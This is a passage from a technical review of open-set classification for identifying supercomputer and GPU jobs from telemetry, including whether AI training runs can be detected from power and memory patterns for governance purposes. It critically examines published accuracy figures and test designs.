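The fraction is a softmax over the negated distances, so it is largest for the nearest centre. If the lowest rejection score is above the threshold, the classifier answers "unknown". Otherwise, it assigns the label with the lowest score. For example, an input at distances of 8, 9 and 9.5 from three centres has a lowest score of about 3, while an input very close to the first centre and far from the others has a lowest score of almost zero.

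Multiplying the two quantities can give a distant input a low rejection score, which Miller and colleagues don't discuss. If three centres are at 10 on their axes, an output of (110, 0, 0) is 100 units from the first centre and about 110.5 from each of the other two, so the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the rejection score is only 0.006. By this measure, the distant input counts as far more familiar than the one at 8, 9 and 9.5. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues adapted the loss to supercomputer jobs in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, and they avoid this problem by applying the threshold to the plain distance from the nearest centre.

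Class anchor clustering raised AUROC on TinyImageNet to 76%, about 18 points above the plain softmax threshold, without lowering accuracy on the known classes.

### Density, boundaries and reconstruction

Another approach is to model what known jobs look like and reject whatever doesn't fit. Density methods estimate how common an input of this kind is among the training examples. A widely used version describes each class by its mean μ_c and calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

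M_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of features that a network has extracted from the input, and Σ describes how the features vary together in the training data. The distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. The classifier labels a job unknown if its distance to every class is above the threshold.

One-class methods learn only a boundary, without estimating the density. A one-class support vector machine is trained to find a function that is positive in a small region around the training examples and negative elsewhere. It can't identify which class a known job belongs to, so an operator who needs the class has to fit one boundary per class or run a separate closed-set classifier.

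Reconstruction methods compress an input to a few numbers and then try to rebuild it from them. The compression keeps only the patterns that were common in the training data, so these methods rebuild familiar inputs more accurately than unfamiliar ones. For the MIT data, one could compress each recording's 28 covariances to five numbers, rebuild all 28, and use the total error to measure unfamiliarity.

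*Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (Jang, Shim and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to computer workloads, using commands sent to memory chips rather than GPU telemetry. Its method, Acorn, cuts each record into pieces of 100,000 commands. It counts how often certain sequences of 7, 11 and 15 commands occur and how often the program uses each area of memory. A classifier uses these counts to pick the most likely known workload, and a reconstruction model fitted only to that workload then checks the choice. If the reconstruction error exceeds that workload's threshold, Acorn labels the workload "unknown".

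Acorn detected unknown workloads with up to 37 percentage points higher accuracy than earlier methods, which suggests that features designed for the data can matter a lot. But data leakage may have inflated this result too, because Jang and colleagues put pieces of the same recording in both the training and the test data. Acorn might reject new recordings of known programs more often than the published results suggest.

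### A background class of other jobs

An operator who has recordings of other programs could add them to the training data as one extra class, "other". This gives the classifier direct evidence of what lies outside the known classes. The extra class also helps with overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class stops confidence in the original classes from rising without limit. In ReLU networks, the extra class eventually outweighs all the others as inputs move farther away.

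Most unknown jobs are not that far from the known classes, though, and for those it matters what the "other" class contains. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they look like cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An "other" class of fluid simulations and rendering jobs could fail in the same way. The classifier would probably put a weather simulation in "other", but the training run of a new language model is likely to resemble BERT more than anything in that class.

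A related technique, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes but trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them for outside examples. Hein and colleagues did something similar with images of random noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. In tests by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure improved the detection of most unknown image classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outside examples used in training. The technique also made the network over ten points less accurate on known objects in altered conditions. In telemetry, the equivalent would be a known network running on a new model of chip, where an operator would still want the classifier to name the network.

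### Does a good closed-set classifier also reject well?

A classifier with 95% accuracy on known networks may not detect telemetry from an unknown one, but experiments on images suggest that the two abilities are related. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network by three methods on standard sets of digits, house numbers and small photographs, and hid some classes during training. Across these experiments, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the hidden ones. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not.

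They also used this link to improve rejection. Longer training, more varied training images and other standard improvements raised the AUROC of a plain softmax threshold on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%. This beat the 76% for class anchor clustering, which suggests that some of the advantage of more elaborate methods came from better general training. An operator with a weak classifier should probably improve it before adding a special rejection method.

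A correlation shows which classifiers reject better than others, but even the best may reject poorly. On ImageNet, a network with 78.8% accuracy on the known classes had an AUROC of 72.8% on the harder unknown ones, so it ranked more than a quarter of the pairs of known-class and unknown-class images in the wrong order.

AUROC also leaves out the decision threshold, and an operator can't reject anything without one. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different error rates:

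| | Where unknown jobs score | AUROC | Unknown jobs accepted when 95% of known jobs are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% below every known job, 20% above every known job | 80% | 20% |
| Detector B | All above the lowest fifth of known jobs and below the rest | 80% | 100% |

In both cases, a random known job outscores a random unknown one 80% of the time. Detector B is still useless at this threshold, because the operator would have to reject at least a fifth of the known jobs before catching any unknown ones. Thresholds can also go out of date. If a software update raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but a threshold set before the update would let more unknown jobs through.

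Results at fixed thresholds are less encouraging than the AUROC figures. Miller and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs and tested it with similar photographs from other classes. When they set the threshold to accept only 1% of the unknown images, the network accepted and correctly named 32.5% of the known ones. Accepting 10% of the unknown images raised this to 73.8%. Li and colleagues instead set thresholds to accept 95% of the known images. Across the 14 image networks they tested, the confidence-based methods accepted on average more than 60% of the unknown ones.

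High accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it pairs from a different task, each with a question and a sentence that might answer it. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pairs, the model also accepted over 92% of the unfamiliar ones.

### When can rejection be learned at all?

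Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to reject unknown inputs from known examples alone. They usually call this task out-of-distribution detection, a broader term for spotting inputs from a different source than the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, considers a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of known and unknown inputs. It defines the task as learnable if a single algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable in every situation as the number of known examples grows.

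No algorithm can do this if the set includes every possible situation. Known and unknown inputs may overlap, and the best way to treat the overlap depends on how common unknown inputs are there, which an algorithm can't learn from the known examples. In telemetry, they would overlap if a known program and an unknown one sometimes produced the same readings.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that the task can remain impossible even with no limit on how many known examples an algorithm can collect before answering. Any finite collection leaves gaps, and when a new job falls in one, the examples can't show whether it is a known type that hasn't appeared there yet or something new.

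Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which the task becomes possible. One is that every unknown input lies more than some fixed distance τ from the region of known inputs. The algorithm can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, because none is that close. At first it also rejects many known inputs, but this error shrinks as training examples cover more of the known region. Another sufficient condition is that the known and unknown regions don't overlap and that either the known or the unknown inputs have a smoothly varying density.

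For GPU jobs, the first condition would require a minimum difference between the telemetry of known and unknown programs. Known jobs alone can't show whether such a difference exists or how large it is. The difference may be large between a language model and a fluid simulation, but close to zero between two language models of similar design.

Fang and colleagues also studied fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They proved that if known and unknown inputs don't overlap, the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital telemetry meets this condition, but it has too many possible inputs for this result to help much in practice. With just 100 possible values per reading, the 3,780 readings in an MIT window have 10^7560 possible combinations, and no set of examples could cover a meaningful share of them.

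Fang and colleagues conclude from this that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic. They suggest that existing methods may do reasonably well in practice because real data often have convenient properties, such as a gap between known and unknown classes. Experiments are needed to find out whether telemetry has these properties.

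### Do these methods ask the right question?

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither confidence thresholds nor distance methods directly measure whether an input comes from outside the known classes, which is what an operator wants to know. A confidence threshold measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and a distance method measures whether the network's features are unusual. Either measurement can be accurate and still be a wrong guide to where the input comes from.

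Their clearest example is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested with dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. To separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, the network needed only features that cats share with dogs. It didn't learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so a later rejection step couldn't use them.

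Li and colleagues measured how much information was missing from the network's features by training a simple classifier on those features for images from both known and unknown classes, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier made errors that better rejection rules could not remove. Larger networks with more training data lost less information, but the largest one tested still had more than 5% error from this cause on unknown classes similar to the known ones. Other errors came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the features that mattered for a particular set of unknown images improved AUROC by more than ten points on average, but a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

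Density models don't compress the input around the known labels in this way, but Li and colleagues show that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left rates inputs as less likely the further right they lie. Because the unknown inputs tend to lie to the right of the known ones, its AUROC is 92%. Nobody could choose the better detector without knowing where the unknown inputs were.

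Despite this objection, rejection methods catch the many unknown inputs that do look unusual to a network. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on a large number of varied classes generally helps, and that an extra class can work if its examples represent the inputs that will turn up later.

Their argument applies especially to a classifier trained on the MIT data. Every labelled job in that dataset was a training run, so all the classes share whatever pattern training leaves in the telemetry, such as the quieter stretch during the optimiser update. That pattern doesn't help tell VGG from ResNet, and the classifier can reach high accuracy without using it. But it would distinguish an unfamiliar training run from an unfamiliar simulation. A rejection method added afterwards might recognise both jobs as new, but it would have to work with features chosen to tell the known classes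 apart.

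## How well has rejection of unknown jobs worked on supercomputers?

Supercomputer operators often don't know what their users are running. Users compile their own programs and give them names like "a.out" or "test". In 2014, Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas, ran about 1.7 million jobs that lasted more than a minute, and its staff had no usable application name for 42% of them (Gallo, White and colleagues, *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*). On Cori, a supercomputer in California, about 42% of the names taken from job scripts were wrong (Li, Cook and Chen, *ARcode*, 2023).

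Several groups have tried to identify programs from telemetry and reject any that the classifier hasn't learned. Most used data from CPUs instead of GPUs, but their results are still the most direct evidence on how rejection works with real computing jobs rather than photographs.

### Taxonomist

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues ran the experiments in *Taxonomist* (2018) on Volta, a 52-node machine at Sandia National Laboratories with two Intel CPUs in each node. Their known classes were 11 benchmarks and simplified scientific programs, such as FT, which computes Fourier transforms, and miniMD, which simulates molecules. They ran each program with three or four inputs, on 4 or 32 nodes.

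Volta's monitoring system recorded 721 metrics per node every second, covering memory, CPU use and network traffic. Taxonomist discards the first and last 40 seconds of a run and reduces each metric to 11 statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, two measures of the distribution's shape, and five percentiles. That gives up to 7,931 numbers for each node.

Taxonomist uses a "one-versus-rest" classifier, with a separate random forest trained to distinguish each of the 11 programs from the other ten. A forest's confidence is the share of its trees that vote for its program. If no forest reaches the threshold, Taxonomist labels the job "unknown". Unlike softmax probabilities, the 11 confidences don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low at once.

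To set the threshold, Ates and colleagues left one program at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier rejected it. They then left out one input of each program and checked whether the classifier still recognised the program. Raising the threshold makes the classifier reject more unknown programs, but also more known programs running on new inputs. A threshold of 0.75 gave the best average result.

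Each label received an F-score, 2PR/(P + R), which combines its precision P and recall R and is high only if both are high.

When the training data included every program and input, the random forests had an F-score of 1.000, compared with 0.931 for an older method that used only power readings. Ates and colleagues call this test unrealistic because an operator will always meet new inputs. Leakage may also have affected these scores, as it may have affected the MIT scores, because Taxonomist treats each node as a separate example and the paper doesn't mention keeping the nodes of one run together.

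In harder tests, Taxonomist recognised most programs with an unfamiliar input unless the threshold was above 0.9, and it usually rejected a program missing from the training data. It did worst on BT and SP, two solvers for partial differential equations that use the machine in similar ways, and tended to mistake one for the other. An unknown class is hardest to reject when it resembles a known one, as Vaze and colleagues also found with photographs.

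### 58,366 jobs from other users

Ates and colleagues then tested Taxonomist on programs unlike the 11 benchmarks. They ran five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker, and also used 58,366 jobs that 28 Volta users had run over six months. They counted "unknown" as the correct answer for all of these jobs, and the random forests had almost perfect F-scores.

A classifier that labeled every job "unknown" would get a perfect score on this test, because the test measures only how often a classifier gives a known name to some other program. It does cover a realistic variety of work. The miners and user jobs also had no part in setting the threshold, so they test it more fairly than the left-out benchmarks do.

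The test can't show how often Taxonomist fails to recognise a known program. The only evidence on that comes from runs of programs that the researchers compiled and configured themselves. If a Volta user had run one of the 11 programs with different settings and Taxonomist had failed to recognise it, the failure would have counted as a success. Several of the 11 programs come from a Sandia project, so Sandia's own users may well have run them. Because the user jobs had no labels, a correct name would then have counted as an error, though this can't have happened often if nearly all the jobs came back as "unknown".

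The F-score also slightly overstates how often unknown jobs are rejected. When every job in a test is unknown, the label "unknown" is always correct, so its precision is 100% and the F-score becomes 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. A score of 0.95 would then mean a recall of about 90%, and almost one job in ten would be labeled as a program it wasn't running.

Gallo and colleagues had tried something similar on Stampede three years earlier, without assuming that they knew the right answer. They trained a support vector machine on 100,000 jobs from known applications and tested it on another 100,000 covering 20 applications. It named 97% of the test jobs correctly, and more than 85% of them passed a confidence threshold of 90%. They then ran the classifier on jobs with no usable name, and at most about a fifth of those passed a threshold of about 80%.

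The contrast suggests that most of the nameless jobs really were different, and Gallo and colleagues think many were programs that users had written themselves. Some of the fifth that passed were probably well-known applications that users had renamed or launched in an unusual way, and the classifier may have named these correctly. Without labels, nobody can separate them from the mistakes, so the fifth that passed isn't an error rate.

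### Tests with one program removed

User jobs lack labels, so an experimenter can test rejection with a labeled program left out of the training data. The result depends heavily on what else is in the test.

Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021), in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, reused part of the Taxonomist data and distinguished two versions of the test. The "soft" version mixes runs of the missing program with runs of the ten programs the classifier has learned, while the "hard" version contains only runs of the missing program. They point out that the Taxonomist experiments included only the soft version.

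The soft test is lenient. If the 11 programs have equally many runs, a classifier that never rejects anything can still label 10 of every 11 runs correctly, or 91%. If it gave all the missing program's runs the same wrong name, its F-score averaged over the classes would be about 0.89. The same classifier would score zero on the hard test. An F-score of 0.95 on a soft test is therefore a much smaller improvement over never rejecting anything than it looks.

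Jakobsche and colleagues tested a much simpler method of their own. It averages one memory metric over the second minute of a run, rounds the result, and looks it up in a dictionary of values from known programs. If there is no match, it labels the program unknown. The method got an F-score above 0.95 when all the programs were known, but they concede that the hard test left room for improvement. One of their examples shows why, since coarse rounding gives both BT and SP the value 7,600 on the first node. A dictionary that contained only SP would therefore return "SP" for a run of BT. Finer rounding separates these two, but a larger dictionary would make such false matches more likely.

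ARcode is a more realistic test of known programs, because it uses 23,665 jobs that Cori's users ran for their own purposes. The jobs cover 12 scientific applications, use between one and 2,048 nodes, and run for between a minute and two days. ARcode takes three measurements (power, memory use and instructions per clock cycle), shrinks each recording to 128 points, and turns it into an image in which each pixel represents the relation between two moments. An image-recognition neural network then classifies the job.

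With no threshold, ARcode correctly identified 89.67% of the jobs, and a random forest using the same three measurements identified 93.81%. Both results are well below the perfect score on Volta's benchmarks, although the Volta classifier used hundreds more metrics.

To test rejection, Li, Cook and Chen removed one application at a time from the training data and left the test data unchanged. This is another easy test, because only about one job in 12 is unknown and a random forest that never rejected anything would still be right about 86% of the time. The random forest was more accurate than ARcode at thresholds below 0.8 and less accurate above that. ARcode's accuracy stayed fairly steady across all thresholds. Its correct and wrongful rejections may have roughly cancelled out, or its confidence scores may have been so high that few jobs fell below any threshold. The published curve combines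 the two kinds of error, so it can't show which explanation is right.

ARcode's largest reported advantage in overall accuracy, almost 19 percentage points, came from a test in which every application was known. At the strictest threshold, it wrongly rejected fewer jobs than the other methods did. High confidence helps in that test but would be harmful if the network were equally confident about unknown jobs.

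### Power patterns on Summit

Karimi and colleagues studied a year of jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with both CPUs and GPUs. The only telemetry they used was each node's power draw, averaged over ten-second periods and across all the nodes in a job.

The researchers divided each job's power recording into four equal parts and calculated 186 features. Most are counts of how often the power rises or falls by a certain amount, such as 50 to 100 watts, within one quarter of the job. A neural network then compressed the 186 features to ten numbers.

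Nobody had recorded what the jobs were, so the team also had to create the classes. They used the DBSCAN clustering algorithm to group jobs whose ten numbers were similar, and kept 119 of these groups as classes. They then trained a classifier using the class anchor clustering loss. The classifier rejects a job if it lies too far from every class centre.

Karimi and colleagues tested rejection by treating some of the 119 classes as known and the rest as unknown. Accuracy was 0.93 with 17 known classes, 0.91 with 67 and 0.87 with 111. They attribute the drop to the known classes taking up more of the space, which leaves less room between them and makes a good threshold harder to find.

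The order of the classes may also have contributed. The team numbered them by type, from jobs that compute heavily to jobs that hardly compute at all, and always took the known classes from the start of the list. With 17 known classes, all the known jobs were heavy computation and most of the unknown ones were not. With 111, the eight unknown classes were all among those that compute least. The share of unknown jobs in the test also fell, from at least 70% to less than 10% if the test followed the class sizes in the paper. The fall from 0.93 to 0.87 is therefore hard to attribute to the number of known classes alone.

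### Accuracy in later months

Karimi and colleagues also trained classifiers on jobs from the earlier part of the year and tested them on later jobs, as an operator would use them. The table gives the average accuracy for the week, month and three months after the training period. The closed-set classifier labeled jobs from classes it had learned, while the open-set classifier also had to handle jobs from other classes.

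| Months of training data | Known classes | Closed-set: week / month / three months | Open-set: week / month / three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.85 |
| 6 | 96 | 0.90 / 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.89 |
| 9 | 96 | 0.87 / 0.92 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.82 |
| 11 | 118 | 0.76 / 0.58 / – | – / 0.85 / – |

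After nine months of training, the closed-set classifier was right 87% of the time in the following week but only 49% over the following three months. The closed-set test included only classes the classifier had already learned, so new kinds of job can't explain the drop. Either the power patterns within those classes changed, or users began to run more jobs from classes the classifier confuses.

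The figure of 0.49 is less certain than the others. All the data come from 2021, so a classifier could be trained on nine months and tested on the next three in only one way, with October to December as the test period. The end of the year may have been unusual, since a classifier trained up to November scored only 0.58 on December. But accuracy over three months of testing never exceeded 0.66 for any length of training, so the decline isn't limited to the last quarter.

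With nine months of training, open-set accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.85 in the first week to 0.82 over three months. This suggests that a classifier can remain fairly good at detecting unfamiliar jobs after it has become bad at identifying familiar ones, which would be useful if the open-set figures mean what they seem to mean.

### What the Summit figures leave out

Karimi and colleagues describe open-set accuracy as accuracy on unknown jobs, but the values they plot against the threshold must also include known jobs. When the threshold distance is very short, the classifier rejects almost everything, so accuracy on unknown jobs alone would be close to 100%. In the plots, accuracy is lowest at those thresholds.

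A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because very different errors can produce the same figure. Suppose a quarter of the test jobs are unknown. One classifier rejects all of the unknown jobs but also wrongly rejects a fifth of the known ones. Another accepts every known job but also accepts 60% of the unknown ones. Both have an accuracy of 0.85, but an operator looking for unfamiliar jobs would want the first, because the second misses most of them.

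The test jobs were also unusually easy to classify. The team used DBSCAN to cluster about 200,000 jobs, and only about 60,000 ended up in the 119 classes. The other 70% were scattered jobs that fitted no cluster, jobs in clusters of fewer than 50, and jobs in clusters with mixed patterns. A live system would have to judge these jobs too. DBSCAN looks for dense groups separated by sparse regions, so removing the scattered jobs also helps create a gap between known and unknown classes. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that rejection can be learned when there is such a gap, but a live system would also receive jobs that fall inside it.

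The labels came from the same ten numbers that the classifier received as input. A high score therefore shows that the classifier can reproduce the clustering, which is useful because clustering a year of jobs can take more than a day, while the classifier gives its result immediately. It doesn't show that the clusters correspond to programs a user would recognise, because one program may produce several power patterns with different inputs, and unrelated programs may produce the same pattern.

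Karimi and colleagues compared fields of science and found that most jobs in both machine learning and aerodynamics belonged to the same broad group, with heavy computation and high power. A new AI training run could therefore fall into a known class alongside airflow simulations, and treating it as familiar would be correct under the classifier's own labels.

### Counting the two errors separately

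Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, report enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. Their classifier examines program files instead of telemetry. It uses fuzzy hashes, short codes that stay similar when files differ only slightly, so it can recognise a new version of a program it has seen. They collected 5,333 files from 92 applications and kept 19 of the applications entirely out of the training data.

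The test set had 852 files from these 19 applications and 1,793 from known ones. For the label "unknown", precision was 0.92 and recall was 0.75. The classifier therefore caught about 640 of the unknown files and labeled the other 210 or so as known applications. It also labeled about 55 of the known files, or 3%, as unknown. Overall accuracy was 89%, even though the classifier missed a quarter of the unknown files.

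Some of those misses weren't real mistakes. The gene-finding program Augustus was installed under two spellings, one listed among the known applications and the other among the unknown ones, so about 14 files counted as errors because the classifier recognised them.

The method can't distinguish between programs that run through Python, because the file it examines is then the Python interpreter, which is the same for all of them. This is a serious gap for detecting AI training, most of which runs through Python.

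### What an operator learns from "unknown"

An "unknown" label means that a job doesn't resemble the examples closely enough, and the label becomes less useful as more jobs receive it. With only 11 known programs, Taxonomist labeled almost all of the 58,366 user jobs unknown. On Stampede, a threshold of about 80% would have left some 570,000 of the year's nameless jobs unidentified. No operator could investigate that many, so rejection helps find suspicious jobs only when the known classes already cover most legitimate work.

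Identifying an unknown job also takes further work. For Summit, Karimi and colleagues propose clustering the rejected jobs every three or four months. If a large new group appears, a staff member looks at its power patterns and decides whether to make it a class, and the team then retrains the classifiers. This keeps the system up to date with common kinds of work, but a single unusual job, however large, would never form a group.

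Operators can also look for other evidence about a rejected job. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) collected data on program files and software libraries from 13,448 jobs run by 12 volunteers on LUMI, a European supercomputer. One user's program had an uninformative name, but the team compared fuzzy hashes and found that it matched a known copy of the climate model ICON on all six characteristics they checked. The libraries it had loaded confirmed that it was weather or climate software. For Python jobs, SIREN lists the imported packages instead, which could show that a job uses machine-learning software. However, a job may load the same packages for inference as for training.

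For some purposes, an operator doesn't need to reject unfamiliar jobs, because a match to a known program that behaves similarly is useful even if the two programs are of different kinds. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches a new GPU program to the known programs that behave most like it, then uses them to predict how the new program will respond to a limit on the chip's clock speed. In tests that held out one of 11 programs at a time, the predictions had an average error of 4%.

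None of these systems identifies what kind of program an unknown job is, which is what matters most for AI governance. Taxonomist gave the same label to cryptocurrency miners and to six months of ordinary work at Sandia. An operator who wanted an alarm for mining would have to add miners to the known classes, and the classifier might still miss a new miner. Detecting training has the same problem. To separate a new training run from a new simulation, a classifier has to learn from jobs labelled as training or not training, as Rahman and Tajdari's did.

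## Can training be recognised in programs the detector has never seen?

A detector that has learned from labelled examples of training can recognise a new training program only if the program leaves traces in the telemetry similar to those in the examples. This is likely, because nearly all neural networks learn by repeating the same few operations. In the largest experiment so far, Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy in labelling ordinary programs missing from its examples. However, their collection had few scientific programs, no production traffic and no category for reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference.

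### What training runs have in common

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In a typical layer, the forward pass multiplies the inputs X by the weights W to get the outputs Y = XW. The backward pass starts with G, a matrix of how much each output contributed to the error, and does two more multiplications. G Wᵀ gives the contribution of each input, which the previous layer needs, and Xᵀ G gives the contribution of each weight. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second while language models were being fine-tuned. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one.

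Training also needs more memory than inference. The product Xᵀ G uses the layer's original inputs, so the GPU has to store these "activations" until the backward pass reaches that layer. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also stores two running averages for every weight. In a common arrangement, the weights, their gradients (the results of the backward pass) and the optimiser's data take up 16 bytes per weight. Training a model with 7 billion weights then needs 112 GB before counting activations, while the weights alone take up 14 GB during inference.

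When many GPUs share a training run, they must combine their gradients before every update. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this cycle using published measurements. The cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by about 30% while the GPUs exchange gradients.

Each part of training can leave a trace, but other work can leave similar ones.

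| Part of training | Possible trace | Other work with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | Long stretches of high power | Reading long prompts, classifying images in large batches, dense linear algebra |
| Activations and optimiser data | High memory use that levels off early in the run | Inference servers that reserve memory in advance, large simulations |
| Weight update | Brief dip in power | Any short phase limited by memory speed |
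| Gradient exchange | Regular drops in power, bursts of data traffic | Simulations whose processors exchange results at every time step |
| Saving a copy of the model | Occasional drop to near the power level of a waiting GPU | Simulations that save their progress |

Inference can also draw power in a regular pattern. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handled a fixed number of requests at a time, the requests tended to start and finish in groups, so the power draw rose and fell in a repeating cycle. Fine-tuning and serving even had the same startup pattern, with two steady levels of power.

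A meter's reading rate limits which signs of training a detector can use. If a training cycle repeats 0.9 times a second, a meter that takes one reading a second will show it as a ten-second cycle. Kimpson and colleagues therefore need at least two readings a second to detect the cycle. Rahman and Tajdari took only one, so their classifier probably relies mostly on slower or less direct patterns.

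Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use can reveal training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as inference. But a power reading measures energy per second, not per token. A server that reads three tokens in the time a training run processes one does about the same amount of arithmetic and may draw about the same power. They also write that their classifier learned to recognise gradient traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. None of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so any such information must have reached the classifier indirectly.

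### A test on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip:

- 867 runs were training. Of these, 446 were ordinary, including image networks and language models with up to 70 billion weights, and 421 were deliberately disguised.
- 352 runs were inference, 264 of them with large language models.
- 185 runs were neither. These included 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, and 34 of an idle GPU.

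All the runs together took about 65 hours, an average of less than three minutes each.

The classifier labels 30-second windows of telemetry, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. It reduces each window to 166 features, of which 117 are simple statistics, such as the mean and the spread, with 13 for each of the nine signals. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, or how closely a signal matches itself after a delay of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The rest include how quickly memory use grows, how long it takes to level off, and how much of the time the GPU is idle.

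A random forest first uses all the features to classify the job as machine learning or something else. If it is machine learning, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The second forest uses ratios and patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, which depend heavily on the chip and the size of the model.

Splitting the decision into two stages avoids a problem with choosing among three labels at once. Suppose a single forest scores a job 0.35 for "other", 0.33 for "training" and 0.32 for "inference". It would label the job "other", even though the two machine learning scores total 0.65. The two-stage design can still miss a new training program, because a program that the first forest misclassifies as a simulation never reaches the second.

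### Which runs each figure covers

The paper contains several accuracy figures, and they answer different questions.

| Result | Missing from the classifier's examples | Jobs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 98.21% accuracy, 98.90% recall, 3.06% false-alarm rate | The runs being tested | 1,396 runs, including disguised ones |
| 100% accuracy | The runs being tested | Undisguised only |
| 97.6% average accuracy | One program at a time | Undisguised only |
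| 99.8% accuracy or higher | One GPU model at a time | Apparently undisguised only |

Rahman and Tajdari introduce the 98.21% as a baseline for undisguised jobs, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include most of the 421 disguised ones. The paper's abstract also describes it as a result for the whole collection. The recall and false-alarm rate reported with it presumably cover the same runs. It is unclear whether these results come from the two-stage classifier or from a single forest. The appendix compares the result with other algorithms using all 166 features, which suggests a single forest.

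For this test, the researchers put all the windows from each run in either the training data or the test data, which prevents the leakage that may have inflated the MIT scores. The training data could still include other runs of the same program, so 98.21% is the accuracy on new runs of mostly familiar programs.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate is measured per 30-second window, not per job. An inference server running all day produces 2,880 consecutive windows, so at this rate it would set off about 88 false alarms. False alarms are probably concentrated, with a few programs causing many and most causing none. The share of non-training jobs flagged at least once could therefore be much higher or lower than 3%.

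This rate is also hard to reconcile with the 100% accuracy on undisguised jobs. All the disguised jobs were training, so every false alarm came from an undisguised inference or non-AI job, and a classifier that was always right about undisguised jobs would have no false alarms. The two figures may come from different tests, or one may count whole runs instead of windows. Adding disguised training to the examples may also have made the classifier more likely to mistake undisguised work for training.

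The 97.6% is the most relevant figure for unseen programs. Rahman and Tajdari removed each of about 90 programs in turn (the paper's totals vary slightly), trained the classifier on the other undisguised programs, and tested it on the missing one. An average of 97.6% could mean that the classifier mislabelled a few windows of every program, or that it was always wrong about two programs and almost always right about the rest. The second case would be worse for a regulator, because watching one of those two programs for longer wouldn't correct the error. The paper doesn't give separate results for each ordinary program.

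Some of the missing programs were also similar to programs among the examples. The inference runs included several sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model, from 3 to 72 billion weights. Recognising one size after learning from the others is easier than recognising a model with a new design.

Leaving out one GPU model tests the classifier on new hardware, not new programs, because its examples included the same programs on other chips. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine GPU models. For the ninth, the B200, the results table gives 99.8% and the text gives 99.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on the variety of chips in the examples. Classifiers that learned from a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs.

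Detection was lower for some of the deliberately disguised jobs.

### Reading a long prompt can look like training

The most informative non-training jobs for a test are hard negatives, which closely resemble training. One way to find them is to look at arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. At low intensity, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, while at high intensity, the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast the program runs. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the boundary between the two at about 206 operations per byte for NVIDIA's H200.

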